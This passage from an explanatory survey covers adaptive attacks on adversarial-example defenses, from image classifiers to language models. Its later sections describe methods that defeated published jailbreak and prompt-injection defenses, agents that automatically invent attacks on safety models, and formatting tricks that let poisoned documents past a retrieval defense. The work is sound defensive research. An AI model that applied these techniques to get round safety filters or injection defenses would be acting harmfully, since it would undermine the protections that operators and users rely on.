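They also tried two adaptive attacks, both taken from earlier work on other defenses, on an ImageNet network. The first averages ten outputs for each image, as EOT does, but this defense always gives the same output for the same image, so averaging changes nothing. The second reverses direction when it stops making progress. The first succeeded on 24.04% of images and the second on 30.12%. The ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 12.38% or 33.83%, depending on the distance measure, so neither adaptive attack was clearly an improvement.

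An attacker who knows this defense can take the simpler option of ignoring the probabilities. The defense never changes the predicted label, so attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, work exactly as they would against the undefended classifier. So do adversarial images made on a substitute model. The main tests covered only attacks that use scores. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, and a strict query limit may stop many of them, but that protection comes from the limit rather than the defense.

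None of this refutes the narrow claim that the defense hinders existing attacks that rely on scores. The operator of a service that has to return probabilities might find it worth using, especially since Javeri and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and about 15% more computing time. The defense makes the returned probabilities less reliable, and on ImageNet the changes in them added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2. An owner who took the 4% as a determined attacker's chance of success would be badly mistaken.

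### Robustness and operational risk

Researchers who assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge often admit that this is rare. Demontis and colleagues tested five kinds of attacker, from one who changes nothing to one who knows the trained weights, and used the last as a reference point for the others. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, says that assuming they know all of that data is generally unrealistic, but keeps the assumption to analyze the worst case. Both works use the assumption as a way of measuring, not as a prediction that such an attacker will appear.

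In the 2022 position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues object that research has drifted away from practice. They argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to the defenses researchers propose. They want threat models to account for what an attack costs.

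This is a stronger objection to using robust accuracy as a forecast than to using gradients in a test. If attackers can get past a phishing detector by cropping a company's logo, the detector's accuracy under PGD does little to predict next month's losses. But testers compute gradients to find errors efficiently, and an attacker who has never computed one can still exploit those errors by trial and error or with someone else's tool. Attackers may also be using simple methods now only because those methods still work.

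Assuming the worst has a cost as well. Barreno and colleagues warn that changes which make an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks generally make it less effective on average. Demontis and colleagues make the compromise explicit by choosing the settings of their detector to maximize

A + λ · S

A is the accuracy without an attack, S is the average accuracy against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and λ is the weight the owner gives to security. An experiment can measure A and estimate S. The choice of λ depends on who is likely to attack and how much harm an error would do, neither of which an experiment can measure.

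Estimating operational risk requires other quantities as well. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 calculating risk from the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. Suppose that simple attackers get past a filter in 2% of attempts and informed attackers in 90%. Defense A lowers only the simple attackers' success rate, to 1%, and Defense B lowers only the informed attackers' rate, to 50%.

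| | Simple attackers succeed | Informed attackers succeed | Overall, if 1% are informed | Overall, if 20% are informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defense | 2% | 90% | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Defense A | 1% | 90% | 1.9% | 18.8% |
| Defense B | 2% | 50% | 2.5% | 11.6% |

An adaptive test would rank B above A, but an owner who faces almost no informed attackers would be right to choose A. B is the better choice when informed attackers make up a fifth of the total. That share is hard to estimate and can change quickly, because once one person publishes a working attack on A, others can run it without understanding how it works.

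## How adaptive attacks became the expected test

Researchers recommended adaptive testing long before it was common. Wagner and Soto called for it in 2002 for intrusion detectors. Carlini and Wagner called for it again in 2017, after breaking ten detectors of adversarial images whose designers mostly hadn't tested them against adaptive attacks. By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, but it was often too weak to reveal the defense's flaws.

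### A definition and a rule about repairs

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defined an attack as adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defense is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model.

A designer whose defense fails can often block that particular attack, perhaps by changing one setting. Under the 2018 definition, the result is a new defense, and someone has to attack it again with knowledge of the change. For example, retraining the PDFrate malware detector on samples from one attack restored its resistance to that attack, but someone still has to test the retrained detector with an attack designed against it.

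The study compares a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. Developers of a classifier set some images aside until the end, because a score they have used to tune the model will be too optimistic. Similarly, if a designer tries 50 settings of a defense against one attack and keeps the setting with the highest accuracy, that setting may be the most robust, or it may just happen to interfere most with that attack. The designer needs to test it with a new attack to find out which.

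The comparison is limited. Test images are usually a random sample of what the model will encounter, so the score is a fair estimate of its accuracy, but an adaptive attack is only the best that one team could devise, so its result may overstate the defense's robustness. As the slides for the talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* point out, a "hold out" set of adversarial examples is not an adaptive attack. Nobody made those examples with the defense in mind, so a final test on them cannot replace one.

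### From two more broken defenses to a written guide

Much of the 2018 advice repeated what Carlini and Wagner had written a year earlier, but the failure of seven of the nine ICLR defenses was new.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini also broke the two white-box defenses at the computer vision conference CVPR. One was Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The other was the high-level guided denoiser, which Uesato and colleagues had already broken with ordinary PGD. Athalye and Carlini used PGD too, and could force any label they chose. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* reports 0% accuracy for both defenses on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, smaller than the designers had considered.

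The denoiser's designers had not claimed that it would resist an informed attacker. They wrote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker to show that some detectors failed even against a very weak opponent, but designers could also use the term to make a weak test sound respectable. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks is not useful, because many published schemes already provide it and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present.

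In their 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues say they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in their 2017 paper, and they discourage other researchers from citing that paper to support this threat model.

The guide is written for reviewers and readers as well as designers of defenses, and its nine authors had between them worked on both attacks and defenses. Papernot had helped design defensive distillation, and Goodfellow and Kurakin had helped design adversarial logit pairing. Both defenses had done badly against stronger attacks. Their involvement probably made the advice harder to dismiss as the view of people who only attack defenses.

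"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) includes a checklist for designers of defenses. They should attack the full defense, adapt the attack's loss function to it, and confirm that this adaptive attack does better than any other. They should also run several attacks and count the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Finally, they should release their code and trained models so that others don't have to rebuild the defense to test it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

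Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all. They also think designers should search for the worst case even when they don't expect an attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

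### What authors and reviewers did next

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, reports that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by early 2020. These figures come from the ten detectors, the nine ICLR defenses and thirteen newer defenses. None of these sets was a random sample, but the trend is too large to be explained by selection. Code also became easier to obtain, as all thirteen of the newer teams published theirs or supplied it on request, compared with four of the nine ICLR teams.

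The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes adaptive evaluation as a convention that the field was quickly adopting. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits this standard with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that attract attention. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

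Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers did not strictly enforce the norm. Three of the thirteen papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, and two of these appeared at ICLR 2020, after the guide was available. Another ICLR 2020 paper included an adaptive attack but devoted much of its main text to oblivious ones.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr and his three co-authors chose defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, looking for papers that each illustrated a different idea. They selected thirteen and reported the results for all of them, so they did not leave out any defense that held up. All thirteen did worse than their designers had claimed. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

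The table shows six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the new attack | Main fault in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that were valid only very close to the image |
| Error-correcting codes (many networks, each answering a yes-or-no question) | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
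| Diverse ensemble (networks trained to differ on the wrong classes) | 48% | 0% | Too few steps |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images), with adversarial training | About 57% | 44% | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the image), with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the random choices |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% | A loss that could rise without fooling the system |

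The last three defenses kept a fair amount of accuracy, but adversarial training can explain most of it. The network used in mixup inference already had 42.5% accuracy without the blending. ME-Net kept 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. ME-Net probably did worse because its designers generated their training examples with a weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

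The diverse ensemble seemed robust because its designers had run PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Three restarts brought it to 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, reduced it to 0%.

A loss can also be wrong in a way that more steps cannot fix. The last defense in the table gives an image the class whose detector has the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. The designers' attack used the highest score among the wrong classes as the loss to maximize. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the two wrong classes score 2 and 1. Adding 10 to all three raises this loss from 2 to 12, but the correct class still has the highest score. The four researchers call such a loss inconsistent. Their attack instead targeted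 one wrong class at a time, raised its score relative to the highest score among the other classes, and kept the best result.

Other designers made their attacks too complicated. One detector rejects an image if its predicted probabilities change too much under random noise, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. The designers' adaptive attack summed four loss terms, two of which had no usable derivative. The attack that replaced it first made a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search to find a point between that example and the original image that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

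None of the thirteen attacks required a new technique. Many defense designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without considering how to adapt it to their own defense.

### From reading a defense to choosing a loss

The attack on a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues shows how much depends on the loss. Their paper, *The Odds are Odd* (2019), assumes that random noise disturbs a classifier's logits more for adversarial images than for natural ones. For the predicted class y and every other class i, the detector computes

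D(x) = [ Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x) ] − average over noise δ of [ Z_y(x + δ) − Zᵢ(x + δ) ]

The first bracket is the lead of the predicted class over class i without noise, and the second is its lead with noise. D is therefore the amount by which noise shrinks the lead. The detector rejects the image if D is above a threshold for any class i. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

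The attackers first asked why existing attacks failed, and split D into its two parts. Here is an example of what they found, using invented numbers and a threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

PGD makes the classifier far more confident than it is on natural images, so noise can greatly reduce the top class's lead over the others. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily pushes the image back across. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack, PGD averaged over noise with EOT. This makes the image more resistant to noise, but the attack still improves its loss by making the lead abnormally large.

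A successful image therefore needs about as much confidence, and about as much resistance to noise, as a natural image. An easy way to get the right confidence is to copy it. The attackers took a natural image xₜ from another class and used PGD to

minimize ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

within the budget. Every resulting image fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them with one source of noise, and 10% in a slower version with ten sources. The attackers then averaged this new loss over the noise, and the detector caught none.

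Both sides knew the defense completely and used EOT, so the difference came from the loss function. The four researchers expected logit matching to fail, however, if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained, because it is hard to make such a network reproduce another image's logits through small changes to the input.

### Why the norm is hard to enforce

If a conference required every designer to run the same attack, that would not be an adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's results on four of the thirteen defenses show the limits of using one attack for every defense. It only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors.

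Without a standard attack, the result depends on the attacker's skill, and a reviewer who has only the paper may be unable to tell whether the defense is robust or the attack was poorly designed. The four researchers described their failed attempts as well as their final attacks because, they argue, the necessary tools were already well known and designers mainly lacked a method. But the researchers were among the most experienced attackers in the field, and a designer who follows the same steps may miss weaknesses they would have found.

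Designers also have little reason to break their own defense, since doing so after months of work usually leaves them with no defense to publish. The 2019 guide recommends that designers switch their frame of mind after that work and try as hard as possible to prove themselves wrong. This is good advice, but it goes against their interests.

Outside researchers have better motives for testing a defense but limited opportunities. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. Their search of ten years of preprints found 1,652 papers that might concern defenses against adversarial examples, but they count just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Released code is also often hard to run. They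 spent a few hours on the code from each of 211 varied defense papers and could reproduce only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

### AI agents as attackers

If too few people have the skill and motivation to design attacks, software could design them instead. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models can do this. An agent receives a paper describing a defense, along with its code, and has to produce adversarial images that fool the defense. The benchmark has 51 implementations from the 46 papers whose code ran, and 24 cleaner versions of published defenses that Google had prepared as exercises.

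In the first results, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be understanding messy research code. Giving the agent an existing paper that explained how to break the defense did not help significantly. A combination of agents using newer models later broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Some of these successes are not definitive breaks, because the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

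By 2026, agents could also invent attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that propose an attack on language models, write the code, test it and build on the results without human involvement. The agents started from more than 30 existing methods and developed new ones that outperformed all of them under a fixed computing budget. In the paper's conference version, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of the test requests against one safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

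The 2020 paper argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That is still a good reason not to rely on a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but it is a weaker objection to an agent that reads the description of a defense and writes an attack for it. Unlike the defense's designer, an agent also has no publication that depends on the defense holding up, although the designer can still choose a weak agent or stop it early.

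### Language-model defenses

Researchers did not automatically carry this norm over when they turned to language models. The two main problems there are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for a user. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that testing was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Designers typically tested their defenses with a fixed list of known attack texts, or with a general-purpose attack algorithm on a small computing budget.

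"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Its attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system and use the scores to improve the next candidates. One version uses gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better candidates, and a third evolves a population of texts. For each defense, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses by hand.

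| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other was bypassed in every case |

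The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defenses. For one of the trained models, the designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because the models that usually judge such tests can be fooled. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

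The new attacks differed from the old ones in effort as well as knowledge, so the gap does not measure the value of knowing the defense. Results against MELON, one of the hidden-check defenses, allow a rough separation of the two factors. MELON runs the system a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The evolving attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with access to the paper and the code. Most of the success against MELON therefore came from a strong search with feedback from the defended system, and knowledge of the design added 19 percentage points.

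Attacking language models is also less routine than attacking image classifiers. PGD is fast and dependable on images, but gradient attacks on text have to choose among separate words and are often unreliable. In a comparison on some of the defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. A designer who runs only automated attacks may therefore miss many weaknesses, although the result doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

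Designers now often report adaptive tests for these systems too. *APEX* (October 2026), a defense for AI agents, reports a 0% attack success rate under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried an automated attack tool on a third benchmark, but it hardly improved on the original attacks, and they left that setting out of their adaptive results. They disclosed this and said that stronger strategies would be needed there. An adaptive attack that barely beats an ordinary one is the warning sign the 2020 paper found in the mixup defense, so the robustness of *APEX* in that setting remains unknown.

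### A retrieval defense that its designers broke

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents that it finds in a database. An attacker who can add documents to the database may be able to plant a false answer. The defense screens documents, ranks the ones it retrieves by trustworthiness, and has three models from different companies compare their answers.

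The defense reduced the success rate of an earlier published attack from 79% to 1%. The next test used an attacker who had read the description of the first layer. This attacker changed only the formatting of the planted documents, and all 500 passed the screening. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defense. On a second collection of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defense and 86% without it.

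Mohanty and colleagues expected the later layers to compensate as long as planted documents made up less than half of those retrieved, but on the main collection the protection broke down at about 21%. The three models also failed together because they read the same documents. When nearly all the documents were false, the models' agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

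Their attacker used no optimization and did not query any model, so these results are not the worst case. Mohanty and colleagues deliberately chose such a weak attacker because a defense's failure against someone who has only read its specification is a clearer warning to anyone considering deploying it.
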